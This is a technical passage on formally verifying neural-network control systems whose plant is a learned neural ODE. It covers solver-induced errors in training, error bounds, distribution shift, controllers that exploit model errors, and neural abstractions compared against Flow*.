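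The competition's file formats allow a learned plant. The organisers distribute plant models as plain MATLAB functions, and a small neural ODE fits into a few lines of such a function. The controllers come in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The complete loop, including the control period and the safety requirement, has no standard format, but the organisers would like one, partly to make it easier for new tools to join.

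Software support is a more serious obstacle. Flow\*, which timed out on nonlinear neural ODEs in 2022, requires the equation for each state to be written out separately. CROWN-Reach uses Flow\* for the plant, so it might have the same difficulty.

Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks and richer plant dynamics. The tanh cruise control plant would be a natural candidate, since its weights are public and every current competitor can verify the original version. With the wider range of starting speeds, it would also be harder than the present benchmark.

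## The trained solver steps and the differential equation that is verified

A reachability tool encloses the exact flow of a learned equation, but training compares the recorded states with the output of a numerical solver, which approximates that flow in finite steps. If the steps are coarse, the solver's output can fit the data while the exact flow does not. The tool then verifies a different system from the one that fits the data. An analytic plant does not have this mismatch if its constants, such as a car's mass, are measured directly.

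### A perfect fit to the wrong equation

Suppose the true plant is dx/dt = −x and a sensor records x every 0.5 seconds. In that time x shrinks to e^(−0.5), or 0.607, of its value. The model is dx/dt = −kx, and training uses Euler's method, the simplest solver, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the state. One step of 0.5 seconds gives

x(0.5) = (1 − 0.5k) x(0)

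The fit is perfect at k = 0.787, and more recordings at the same interval would not change that value. But the exact flow of dx/dt = −0.787x shrinks a state only to 0.675 of its value in 0.5 seconds. After five seconds, the state is 2.9 times its correct value.

Better solvers reduce the error. The table shows the perfect fit for several of them on the same data:

| Solver between two recordings | Network evaluations | Learned k | Error of the exact flow after 5 s |
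|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Euler step | 1 | 0.787 | +190% |
| 5 Euler steps | 5 | 0.952 | +27% |
| 50 Euler steps | 50 | 0.995 | +2.5% |
| 1 fourth-order Runge-Kutta step | 4 | 1.0008 | −0.4% |

Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, give the general rule for linear equations. One solver step of length h multiplies the state of dx/dt = λx by a number p(λh), which for Euler's method is 1 + λh. Training on data from the true λ therefore finds a value λ̂ with

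p(λ̂h) = e^(λh)

This equation can have several solutions. A second-order Runge-Kutta step of 0.5 seconds fits the data above perfectly at both k = 1.077 and k = 2.923. At k = 2.923, the exact flow multiplies a state by 0.232 over that step instead of 0.607.

In the Euler example the learned state decays too slowly, which might only make a proof harder. When the plant oscillates, the learned state can instead decay too fast. Suppose a linear model is trained with one Euler step per recording on a frictionless oscillator that has an angular frequency of 2 radians per second and is recorded every 0.1 seconds. The exact solution of the learned equation loses 63% of its amplitude in five seconds, while the real oscillator loses none. A tool could correctly prove that the model's amplitude falls below half its initial value, but this would be false for the plant.

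Training with other solvers can produce an unstable equation for a damped system. Lu and Tsai trained a network on a damped pendulum with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta solver. The solver's output matched the data well, but the accurately computed trajectory of the learned equation swung wider and wider. They also fitted the two coefficients of a convection-diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads. The true diffusion coefficient was 0.01. With steps of 0.01, explicit Euler gave 0.0299 and implicit Euler, which uses the rate at the end of the step, gave −0.0100. A negative coefficient describes a substance that concentrates instead of spreading. This test had no network, so the gap between the solver's steps and the equation also affects physical equations whose constants engineers fit through a solver.

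Lu and Tsai warn that smaller steps or a higher-order explicit solver do not generally fix the problem. The damping can still have the wrong sign, but the error shrinks because λ̂ tends to λ as the step goes to zero. With a third-order Runge-Kutta solver, the learned version of the frictionless oscillator would grow at every small step size, but by only 0.3% in five seconds at steps of 0.1 seconds.

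For nonlinear plants, *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) describes what the network learns as a series in the step length. If f is the true vector field and the solver takes Euler steps, the series begins

f(x) + (h/2) f′(x) f(x) + …

where f′ is the Jacobian. For f(x) = −x and h = 0.5, these two terms give −0.75x, and the later terms bring this to −0.787x. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) tested the prediction with Euler, midpoint and fourth-order Runge-Kutta solvers. The trained networks followed the modified equation more closely than the true one.

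### Changing the solver after training

If a model has learned a real differential equation, a more accurate solver should not make its predictions worse. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (later retitled *ResNet After All?*). They trained classifiers on two artificial datasets and two standard image datasets, using Euler or fourth-order Runge-Kutta steps of various lengths, and then changed the solver or the step length.

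When models were tested with the solver used in training, accuracy did not clearly depend on step length. But when a model trained with coarse steps ran on a more accurate solver, its accuracy dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when the training steps were shorter than a critical length, which differed between datasets and was longer for Runge-Kutta than for Euler. Solvers that choose their own steps showed the same transition, depending on their error tolerance, so using one does not by itself prevent the drop.

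A plant model needs accurate trajectories, whereas a classifier's trajectories can shift considerably without any loss of accuracy, because its output changes only when the final state crosses a boundary between classes.

In the trajectories studied in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), halving the time step made a model trained with Euler steps less accurate, although it made the ordinary Euler method more accurate on the true equation. Models trained with midpoint or fourth-order Runge-Kutta steps stayed accurate.

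The newest experiment, in Farenga and Manzoni's *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026), supports the same conclusion. They trained models of a spinning rigid body, an oscillator that settles into a cycle and a self-propelled particle, then ran each model with three solvers and with steps from 0.0001 to well above the training step. Models trained through Euler steps were accurate only with Euler's method at the training step. Finer steps increased the error until it levelled off, and higher-order solvers did not help at any step size.

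The errors also changed how the systems behaved. The learned rigid body lost about 15% of its energy over the test period, although the real one conserves energy. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, training with coarser steps made an unstable rest point stable, so the learned trajectories settled there while the true ones keep moving. A safety proof that relied on the plant coming to rest would not hold for the real system. But all the solver-trained models in this comparison used Euler steps, so the results are weak evidence about plants trained with better solvers.

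### A bound on the gap

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compute a proven bound on the difference between one Euler step and the exact flow. A residual network adds the output of its layers to its input. If those layers compute g, the network is

y = x₀ + g(x₀)

which is one Euler step of length 1 for the neural ODE dx/dt = g(x). Earlier work, including *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019), had already estimated the difference between such networks and their neural ODEs. Sayed and colleagues instead compute a set that contains every possible difference for a given set of starting states.

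They assume that g is continuously differentiable and does not depend explicitly on time, and they compare the two models only at time 1. Taylor's theorem then gives

φ(x₀, 1) = x₀ + g(x₀) + ½ g′(x\*) g(x\*)

where x\* is the state at some unknown moment between 0 and 1. Since nobody knows which moment, the method covers all of them:

1. Compute a reachable tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to time 1.
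2. Bound ½ g′(x) g(x) over every state in the tube. The result is the error set E.

The unknown moment can differ between state variables, so the error may not equal the formula's value at any single state. Sayed and colleagues enclose all the values in a box, which also covers this case.

For an Euler step of length h, the last term becomes ½h² g′(x) g(x). In the example with k = 0.787 and h = 0.5, this is 0.077x. A state that starts at 1 stays between 0.675 and 1 during the step, so the error lies between 0.052 and 0.077. The actual error is 0.675 − 0.607 = 0.068.

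The error set E can be used to prove either model safe from the set computed for the other. Adding E to the residual network's output set gives a set that contains every state of the neural ODE at time 1. Adding −E (E with all signs reversed) to the neural ODE's reachable set gives a set that contains every output of the residual network. If the enlarged set lies inside the safe set, the model whose states or outputs it contains is safe. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

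Sayed and colleagues tried both directions on the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor, with a safe set that restricts its first two variables. The largest error in any variable was 0.064. An earlier bound multiplies this error by (e^L − 1)/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the vector field. With L = 3.62, the result is 0.64. The new error set was small enough to prove safety in both directions, but with the older bound the enlarged sets extended well outside the safe set.

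Verifying the neural ODE through the residual network may not save computation, because the method first computes the neural ODE's reachable tube. The end of that tube already encloses the states at time 1, so a tool could compare it with the safe set directly. Verifying the residual network through the neural ODE is more useful for a learned plant. If training used single Euler steps, the discrete model is the one that fits the data, and the error set can be used to extend a proof about the differential equation to that model. However, the bound covers only one step, and errors can accumulate over the many steps of a control loop.

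### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train with a tighter tolerance, shorter steps or a higher-order solver, though this requires extra network evaluations in every training step. In the table above, one Runge-Kutta step is more accurate than 50 Euler steps and needs fewer network evaluations, so raising the order is the better choice there. Lu and Tsai recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which uses the rate halfway between the old and new states. For linear systems, this rule never turns damping into growth or growth into damping. But each step requires solving an equation for the new state, and in the example the rule gives k = 0.980, which still leaves an 11% error after five seconds.

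Farenga and Manzoni train the network without a solver, using a form of gradient matching. They draw straight lines between neighbouring recordings and train the network to match each line's slope at random points along it. On the data from dx/dt = −x, this gives k = 0.960 and an error of 22% after five seconds, compared with 190% for one Euler step, which takes a similar amount of computation. The remaining error comes from replacing a curve with straight lines, so it falls as recordings become more frequent. As in other forms of gradient matching, noise is the main concern, and Farenga and Manzoni leave its effect largely unexplored.

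Testing the finished model at finer steps takes only a few simulations. In the Euler example, replacing one step of 0.5 seconds with two of 0.25 changes the prediction from 0.607 to 0.645, which exposes the problem. Ott and colleagues built this check into training. Their algorithm periodically compares the training solver with a more accurate one, shortens the step if accuracy drops and otherwise cautiously lengthens it. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, it used an average of 9.8 network evaluations per training iteration, while a manual search had placed the critical number between 9 and 16. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 95.6% instead of 96.5%. For a plant, the comparison should use predicted states instead of class labels. Such a test cannot prove that there is no gap, because it covers only the states tested.

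A tool can also verify the discrete steps themselves by treating the trained model as a step map. The proof then covers only the sample times and holds only for the trained step length. A Runge-Kutta step also feeds the network's output back into the network three times, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. Xie and Alanwar's proofs are about discretised loops, so they do not fully cover an analytic plant, but they would exactly cover a plant model trained with the same Runge-Kutta steps.

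Finally, a tool can keep the differential equation and add a disturbance large enough to cover the discretisation error. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses neural ODEs with bounded disturbances in this way to cover the error of approximating a known model. The disturbance enlarges the reachable set. In the Euler example with x starting at 1, it must be as large as 0.213 per second. If the tool allows that amount at all times, the computed set after five seconds runs from −0.25 to 0.29, although the true state is 0.007. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) found no reachability method designed for neural ODEs with such disturbances. It relied on the general tools SpaceEx and Flow\*, with the network written out as explicit formulas for Flow\*.

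Engineers need none of these remedies if they have a proven bound on the model error, meaning the difference between the learned and the real vector field. Unlike a prediction error measured with the training solver, such a bound already includes any distortion that solver introduced into the learned vector field.

### The tool's own integration

A reachability tool also has to integrate the differential equation, and its errors are separate from those of the training solver. Suppose a tool analyses dx/dt = −x with x starting between 0.8 and 1.2, and advances both endpoints by one Euler step of 0.5 seconds. It returns the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The true reachable set at that time runs from 0.485 to 0.728, so the result is not sound because it misses the reachable states above 0.6.

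The term ½h² g′(x) g(x), which here equals 0.125x, also corrects this. During the step x stays between 0.485 and 1.2, so the error lies between 0.06 and 0.15. Adding this range gives an interval from 0.46 to 0.75, which contains the true set. Rigorous tools enclose the error of every step similarly, usually with higher-order formulas. A smaller step makes an ordinary solver more accurate but not sound, because the error still has no proven limit. The bound of Sayed and colleagues also depends on a sound enclosure, because the error set may be too small if the reachable tube in its first step misses a state.

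Coarse integration can hide the training gap. For the learned equation dx/dt = −0.787x, the same unsound Euler step returns the interval from 0.485 to 0.728. This is exactly the real plant's reachable set, because the step repeats the error that training compensated for. A rigorous tool returns at least the interval from 0.540 to 0.810, which is correct for the learned equation but misses some of the real plant's states.

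## From a safe model to a safe system

A safety proof about a learned plant supports a claim about the real system through an argument with three premises:

1. The computed set contains every trajectory of the learned plant under the controller.
2. Every trajectory of the real system is a trajectory of the learned plant.
3. The computed set does not overlap the unsafe set.

If all three premises hold for the same initial states and the same time span, the real system is safe. A sound reachability tool establishes the first and checks the third. Ordinary training does not establish the second, because it reduces prediction error on recorded data, and the premise also covers unrecorded trajectories.

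Taken literally, the second premise is almost always false, because a trained network never matches a machine exactly. A weaker version can be true, in which every real trajectory is a trajectory of the learned plant plus a disturbance within a known limit. The tool then has to include the disturbance, as it does for a neural abstraction, which makes the computed set larger.

Without such a limit, neither a safe nor an unsafe verdict carries over to the real system. Suppose that x starts at 0, that states above 1 are unsafe, and that the learned plant and its controller together follow dx/dt = −x + 0.97. The state approaches 0.97 without exceeding it, so a tool correctly reports that the model is safe. If the real system follows dx/dt = −x + 1.02, the model's vector field is wrong by only 0.05, but the real system enters the unsafe set after about 3.9 seconds. If the two equations are swapped,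 the tool finds a violation in the model that never occurs in the real system.

If the model's error has a proven bound, a safe verdict can carry over to the real system, but an unsafe verdict may still be wrong because the violation may depend on a disturbance that never occurs. In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) add an estimated error set to a learned plant and classify the controller as unsafe if the resulting tube touches an unsafe region, though "unknown" would be more accurate.

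It can also be unclear which model is wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a formal car model yielded many counterexamples for two networks that had driven flawlessly in their simulators. The paper attributes this mismatch to the simulator, but it notes that the formal model can also be wrong.

### How a small error grows

Let x be the state of the real system, which follows dx/dt = f(x), and y the state of the learned one, which follows dy/dt = g(y). Both start at the same point. Suppose that the model error |f(x) − g(x)| is never more than e and that g has the Lipschitz constant L. The gap d = |x − y| grows no faster than |f(x) − g(y)|, and

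|f(x) − g(y)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ e + L·d

The term e is the error that the model adds at each moment. The term L·d is the learned plant's reaction to the gap that already exists. Since the gap starts at zero, it can never exceed the solution of dD/dt = e + L·D, which is

D(t) = (e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1)

Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, derive the same bound from Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about growth of this kind. The table shows the bound for e = 0.05. The last column is for a system that contracts at rate 1, meaning any two trajectories approach each other at least as fast as exp(−t).

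| Time | L = 1 | L = 2 | Contracting at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.086 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 2 s | 0.32 | 1.3 | 0.043 |
| 5 s | 7.4 | 551 | just under 0.05 |

In a control loop, L has to include the effect of the controller, which gives different commands when the two states differ. This gives L = Lₓ + LᵤL_N, where, as before, Lₓ and Lᵤ are the plant's Lipschitz constants with respect to the state and the input, and L_N is the controller network's. The bound also holds when the controller keeps its command constant during each control period.

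The formula gives the tightest bound that follows from e and L alone. If the learned plant is dy/dt = y, the real one is dx/dt = x + 0.05, and both start at 0, then y stays at 0 while x reaches 7.4 after five seconds, which is the largest gap the formula allows.

A model with a small vector-field error can therefore still make useless predictions. Janvier and colleagues trained neural ODEs on the orbit of one body around another and tested them over 100 seconds. A model trained on stretches of two solver steps had a slightly smaller vector-field error than one trained on five, but its trajectory error was 4.9 × 10¹⁵, compared with 0.017 for the five-step model. The five-step model had learned the Jacobian more accurately. This matters because, as Janvier and Meunier explain in *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026), the prediction error over two steps depends on both the vector-field error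 and the mismatch between the true and learned Jacobians.

### Where the bound is pessimistic

The Lipschitz constant does not show whether the vector field's reaction increases or reduces the gap. For dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x it is 1 in both cases, although trajectories separate in the first and converge in the second. For a system that contracts at rate λ, the gap instead obeys dD/dt = e − λD at worst, which gives

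D(t) = (e/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))

This never exceeds e/λ. With e = 0.05 and λ = 1, the standard bound after five seconds is about 148 times as large.

Many systems contract only if the distance weights some directions more than others. *Learning Certified Control using Contraction Metric* (2020) proves a bound for this case that multiplies e/λ by a factor that depends on how unequal the weights are. If the squared distance weights one direction up to 100 times as heavily as another, the factor is 10 and the limit rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Engineers can check contraction on the learned plant and controller without knowing the real plant, but they still need e.

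The standard bound also treats all variables alike. In the cruise control example, a constant error of 0.1 in the ego car's equation for da/dt moved the predicted position by about half a metre in five seconds. Without air drag, the Lipschitz constant of the car's three equations is √5, or about 2.24, so the bound is more than 3,200 metres. It allows for errors in every variable to reinforce each other, but in this car an error in position doesn't affect the other variables.

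*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) concludes that Grönwall's inequality with a single constant is useful only over very short times. It suggests using a matrix of constants and recomputing it for each short time interval, over only the small region the solution can occupy. Reachability tools can do something similar by adding the error to the learned plant as a disturbance and computing the reachable set directly.

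However tight the calculation is, the error bound e must hold wherever the real system goes, because the derivation uses the model error at the real state x. A bound that holds only near the recorded data is of no use once the system leaves that region.

### Controllers that leave the data

The controller determines which states the plant visits. Suppose a plant model is learned from recordings of a car braking at up to 4 m/s², and it extrapolates linearly to harder braking commands. The real tyres start to slide at 8 m/s². If the controller brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s, both the model and the real car stop in about 113 metres. If it commands 12 m/s², the model stops in 37.5 metres but the real car takes 56. A tool could prove that the model always stops within 40 metres, even though the real car would overshoot that limit by 16 metres.

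Machine-learning researchers call such a change between training data and use a distribution shift. Test data held out from the same recordings as the training data do not reveal it. Gupta and Hwang estimate their error set from a validation portion of the dataset used to train the plant model. In the braking example, neither the training portion nor the validation portion contains hard braking, so the estimated error would be small for hard braking, where the real error is large.

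More data from the same situations do not help either. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) proves this for a known model with an unknown error, a finite number of recorded transitions and a fixed sequence of commands. Suppose the commands take the plant to a state with no recordings nearby. The error can then contain a smooth bump that has height a at that state and is zero at every recorded point. Adding or subtracting the bump gives two possible plants that fit the data equally well, but their next states differ by 2a.

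The data do not bound a. A method guaranteed to cover every plant consistent with the data must therefore return either no result or an infinitely wide tube. The same construction works with a feedback controller, because the two plants receive identical commands until their states reach the bump.

Trained models do fail in this way. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) used a Duffing oscillator that settles into one of two long-term behaviours depending on where it starts. They trained three common kinds of model, 50 times each, on trajectories that all led to the same behaviour. The models reproduced these trajectories but generally got the other behaviour wrong.

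In another test, Göring and colleagues took networks that had already learned both behaviours and continued training them on data from only one. The error on the other behaviour rose about 20-fold, while the error on the one used for training hardly changed. An accurate plant model can therefore become less accurate in rarely visited states when engineers update it with data from routine operation.

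### Controllers trained on the learned plant

Engineers often also train the controller on the learned plant, because trial and error on a real machine is slow and dangerous, but this makes the shift worse. If the training rewards short travel times, it favours late, hard braking, which works well in the model only because the model overestimates the tyres' grip. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation and describes it as the central vulnerability of controllers trained on learned models.

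*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of controllers in the opposite order from their real performance. The paper proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible controllers is large. The theorem guarantees only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that training will find it or that real performance will be much worse.

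*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual rewards differed little when a controller swung up a simulated two-link pendulum. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which corrects the model's errors with new measurements. This is encouraging for average performance, but a safety proof covers a whole time span in advance, so it cannot rely on later measurements to correct the model's state.

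If a controller exploits an error in a learned plant model, verification on the same model cannot detect this, because the error is part of what the tool analyses. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains controllers on a neural plant model and guides the training with reachability computations on that model. The procedure can find a controller that is safe for the model, but it can also favour one whose safety depends on the model's errors. Testing the controller on a second plant model, trained on different data, would be a better check, although it would still miss errors that both models share.

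Training can also bias the plant model towards a favourable verdict. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large reachable sets when training their plant models. This makes the models easier to verify, but a model can reduce the penalty by contracting faster than the real machine does. The computed set would then be small because of an error in the model.

### A tight set around the wrong trajectory

Even a tight reachable set can miss the real trajectory. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with a method that estimates one error bound from all recordings and applies it everywhere. They tested it on a point mass whose planned commands led into a region without data. The method certified every plan as safe, but half the plans were unsafe, and none of the tubes contained the true trajectory.

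On a more realistic car model, more data made the problem worse. With 25 recordings, 42.2% of the tubes contained the true trajectory, but with 400 recordings only 4.5% did. The extra recordings came from the same corridor as before, so they reduced the estimated error and narrowed the tubes without adding information about the region where the plans went.

A tool that allows for model error can still compute a reachable set that is too small. Shen and Chou represent sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances by a box of possible states around the estimated starting state. This box covers errors present at the start, but model error acts continuously. If the plant contracts at rate 1, an initial uncertainty of 0.05 shrinks to 0.0003 after five seconds, while a constant error of 0.05 in the vector field shifts the state by almost 0.05. Frequent replanning from new measurements reduces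 the problem while a robot is operating, but it does not make a proof completed beforehand valid.

### Analytic plants are wrong too

One objection is that the second premise also fails for equations derived from physics. No car has exactly the drag coefficient in its model, yet engineers still use such models to verify control systems.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, provide a clear example. They trained 12 neural network controllers for a small racing car, using an analytic model of the car and of its LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The tool Verisig proved for seven of them that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. They then drove the real car ten times with each controller in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then uncovered. The table shows how many runs ended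 without hitting a wall:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner reports no obstacle, and the model did not account for this. One verified controller was safe in nine of ten runs with the shiny surfaces covered, but in none with them uncovered. The training algorithm made more difference than verification did. With the surfaces uncovered, the six controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for the six trained with the older DDPG.

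The usual reply to the objection is that an analytic plant's errors are mostly in a few parameters with known physical ranges. If the drag coefficient of the cruise control car is uncertain by 50%, the tool can let it take any value from 0.00005 to 0.00015. At 30 metres per second, this allows an error of 0.045 in the rate of change of acceleration. At 40 metres per second, it allows 0.08, even if nobody has recorded the car at that speed, because the law of air drag applies the same coefficient range at new speeds.

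*ConDR* (2026) tested a margin for this kind of error in a pursuit problem, where a safety filter has to prevent a collision. The pursuer was faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. The collision rate stayed the same until the mismatch roughly equalled the filter's safety margin, and then rose.

A network has no comparable structure. Suppose the car was recorded only at speeds up to 30 metres per second. One extra neuron and a constant are enough to add the term 1 + tanh(v − 40) to the learned equation. This term changes the result by about four billionths at 30 metres per second, too little for any sensor to detect, but by 1 at 40 metres per second, more than six times the effect of air drag at that speed. None of the weights has a physical range that would rule out such a term.

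Göring and colleagues prove that a single suitable trajectory can determine the whole vector field if the model consists of a given list of functions with unknown coefficients and the list contains the right functions. They also prove that, for a sufficiently flexible network and a system with several long-term behaviours, infinitely many models fit the training region perfectly but are wrong elsewhere. The analytic form is an advantage only if it is correct. When they left out the cubic term of the Duffing equation, the fitted formula was at best accurate only near the data.

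The racing car shows the same limitation, since no range for its mass or motor constants would have accounted for the missing laser beams. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) lists sensing and computing delays alongside vehicle dynamics as causes of the gap between simulation and reality. But Ivanov and colleagues could identify the fault. When they removed five beams near the corner in simulation, the car crashed much as it had in the hallway. Engineers can add a known fault like this to the model, whereas an error in a network's weights can rarely be traced to a physical cause.

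### How much known equations help

A partly learned plant lies between these cases. If the network models only air drag, its only input is speed, and ten evenly spaced recorded speeds would cover the range reasonably well. A fully learned plant with six states and two commands has eight inputs, so covering it just as densely would take 100 million combinations.

The theorem of Huang and colleagues already assumes a known model and applies to whatever is left unknown, so even with known equations, the error in the network's part must be bounded some other way. The form of the equation can sometimes provide a bound. Suppose the drag term is −n(v)v², and the last layer of the network keeps n between 0 and 0.0003. If the real coefficient also lies in that range, the error is at most 0.0003v² at every speed, with or without data. At 30 metres per second that is 0.27. The bound can fail if the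 missing force does not follow this law. A hill, for example, slows the car even at low speed.

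## Proven error bounds when the equations are known

If engineers have the plant's equations, a computer can prove a bound on the model error for every state in a region, including states that nobody has sampled. It may seem pointless to train a network on known equations, but some equations are awkward for reachability tools, and a network can be a simpler substitute. Abate and colleagues introduced neural abstractions for this purpose. A neural abstraction consists of a network g and a number e such that

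|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every state x in a region X

where f is the known vector field. Together they define a neural ODE with a disturbance,

dx/dt = g(x) + d, with |d| ≤ e

The disturbance d can take any value within the limit at any moment.

### A tank with an awkward equation

One of the test models is a water tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that grows with the water level x:

dx/dt = 1.5 − √x

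The level starts between 0 and 0.01 and has to stay below 2 for two seconds. The slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches zero, so f is not Lipschitz continuous there, and methods that rely on its derivatives fail. Two ReLU neurons are enough for a rough abstraction:

g(x) = 1.4375 − 2 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(x − 0.25)

For levels between 0 and 2.25, this network never differs from f by more than 0.0625.

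Abate and colleagues prove that every trajectory of the known model that stays in X is also a trajectory of the abstraction. Take any such trajectory x(t) and define

d(t) = dx/dt − g(x(t))

Because x(t) obeys the known equation, the abstraction would need the disturbance d(t) = f(x(t)) − g(x(t)) to follow x(t). This disturbance never exceeds e in size, so the abstraction allows it, and x(t) is one of the abstraction's trajectories.

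The proof does not require f to be Lipschitz continuous or its trajectories to be unique. In another test model, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = √x, both variables can start at zero and then either stay there forever or grow, with x = t⁴/144. Both trajectories satisfy the equations, and the abstraction includes both.

The error bound is proven only for states in X, so trajectories must stay in X for it to apply. A tool can check this on the abstraction. If the abstraction's reachable tube stays in the interior of X, no trajectory of the known model can leave X, because the tube contains each trajectory up to the moment it would leave.

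After two seconds, the abstraction's reachable set for the tank level runs from 1.28 to 1.44. The level only rises during that time, so it stays below 2, and the known model is safe. The known model's true levels after two seconds lie between 1.299 and 1.302.

An unsafe verdict for the abstraction, unlike a safe one, does not necessarily hold for the known model. If the limit were 1.4 instead of 2, the abstraction would violate it, but only if the disturbance stayed close to +0.0625 most of the time. In the known model, the difference f − g is positive at some levels and negative at others, so its effects largely cancel, and the level stays below 1.4 for the full two seconds.

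### Training against a solver

To find g and e, Abate and colleagues alternate between training and proof:

1. Sample states from X and calculate f at each one.
2. Train g to match these values.
3. Estimate e from the largest error on the samples, plus a margin.
4. Use dReal, a solver for formulas with real numbers, to search all of X for a state where the error exceeds e.
5. If dReal finds such a state, add it and some nearby states to the samples and return to step 2. If dReal proves that there is none, stop.

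The training data are computed directly from the equations, so they contain no sensor noise. Training also needs no numerical integration, so it avoids the solver errors that distort plant models learned from recordings.

Suppose the samples for the tank are the levels 0, 0.25 and 2.25. The network 1.5 − 2 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(x − 0.25) matches f exactly at all three. But if the tolerance is 0.07, dReal can return the level x = 1, where the error is 0.125. Once this level is added to the samples, training can lower the constant term from 1.5 to 1.4375, which reduces the largest error to 0.0625.

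Training minimises the average error, but the proof depends on the largest error. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* reports proven error bounds of 0.08 to 0.10 for trained networks with 12 ReLU neurons on the tank, for levels between 0 and 2. The hand-made network above has a smaller bound with only two neurons, so the trained networks were far from the best possible.

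*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) applies the same loop to a network that represents the reachable set instead of the vector field. The solver bounds how far the network is from satisfying the differential equation that defines the set.

### One linear system per activation pattern

For lack of a reachability method for neural ODEs with disturbances, Abate and colleagues converted the network into a hybrid automaton, which has a linear equation for each of its modes. A ReLU neuron is "on" where its input is positive and "off" elsewhere. As long as no neuron switches, the network is linear. The tank's two neurons have four possible patterns:

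| First neuron | Second neuron | Water level | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 0.25 | dx/dt = 1.4375 − 2x + d |
| On | On | 0.25 to 2.25 | dx/dt = 1.0625 − 0.5x + d |
| Off | Off | Only 0 itself | Not needed |
| Off | On | Impossible | None |

The automaton therefore has two modes. The fastest trajectory reaches the boundary at 0.25 after 0.196 seconds and the slowest after 0.226 seconds. Between those times, the reachable set lies partly in each mode, so the tool has to follow two pieces.

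For a network with one hidden layer, g(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, let C be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The mode's equation is then

dx/dt = Ax + c + d, with A = W₂CW₁ and c = W₂Cb₁ + b₂

With two state variables, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and these lines divide X into polygons, each with one mode.

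The number of patterns doubles with every neuron, but most of them do not occur in X. The network for a jet engine model has 26 neurons and over 67 million patterns, but only eight modes. To find the modes, the program goes through the neurons one at a time and splits the current piece of X only if the neuron switches inside it. It allows a transition between any two modes whose regions share a corner. This may include transitions that no trajectory makes, which can enlarge the computed set but cannot make it exclude a reachable state.

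*Hyperlyve* (2026) does this kind of enumeration over 150 times faster than competing tools by processing many regions in parallel, though it is meant to prove stability rather than compute reachable sets. Faster enumeration would allow larger networks, but the reachability tool would still have to handle all the modes. Abate and colleagues note that such tools are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

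### Comparison with Flow\*

Abate and colleagues computed the reachable sets of their automata with SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid automata with linear equations, and compared the whole procedure with running Flow\* on the original equations. The time horizons were between one and two seconds:

| Model | States | Flow\* | Neural abstraction | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.3 s | 215 s | 8 |
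| Steam governor | 3 | 62 s | 219 s | 29 |
| Exponential | 2 | lost precision after 1,034 s | 308 s | 12 |
| Water tank | 1 | no result | 49 s | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | no result | 19 s | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | no result | 59 s | 32 |

The last three models contain square or cube roots of quantities that can be zero. Flow\* needs the derivatives of these roots, which are infinite at zero. The exponential model is smooth, but its equation for dx/dt contains sin(exp(y³ + 1)), and Flow\*'s error grew out of control even with polynomials of order 30.

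Abate and colleagues' neural abstraction method was about 165 times slower than Flow\* on the jet engine and 3.5 times slower on the steam governor, so their description of the two tools' performance on ordinary models as comparable is generous. The argument for neural abstractions depends on the results for the other four models.

Proving the error bound took most of the time on the two slow models. For the jet engine, the proof in dReal took 194 seconds, training took 19 and the reachability analysis in SpaceEx took 1.8. For the steam governor, SpaceEx took 0.5 seconds, compared with 62 for Flow\*. Engineers can reuse an abstraction for other starting sets and unsafe sets in the same region. On the steam governor, reuse would save time from the fourth verification problem onwards, though the abstraction may be too coarse to solve all of them. On the jet engine, reuse would never save time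 overall.

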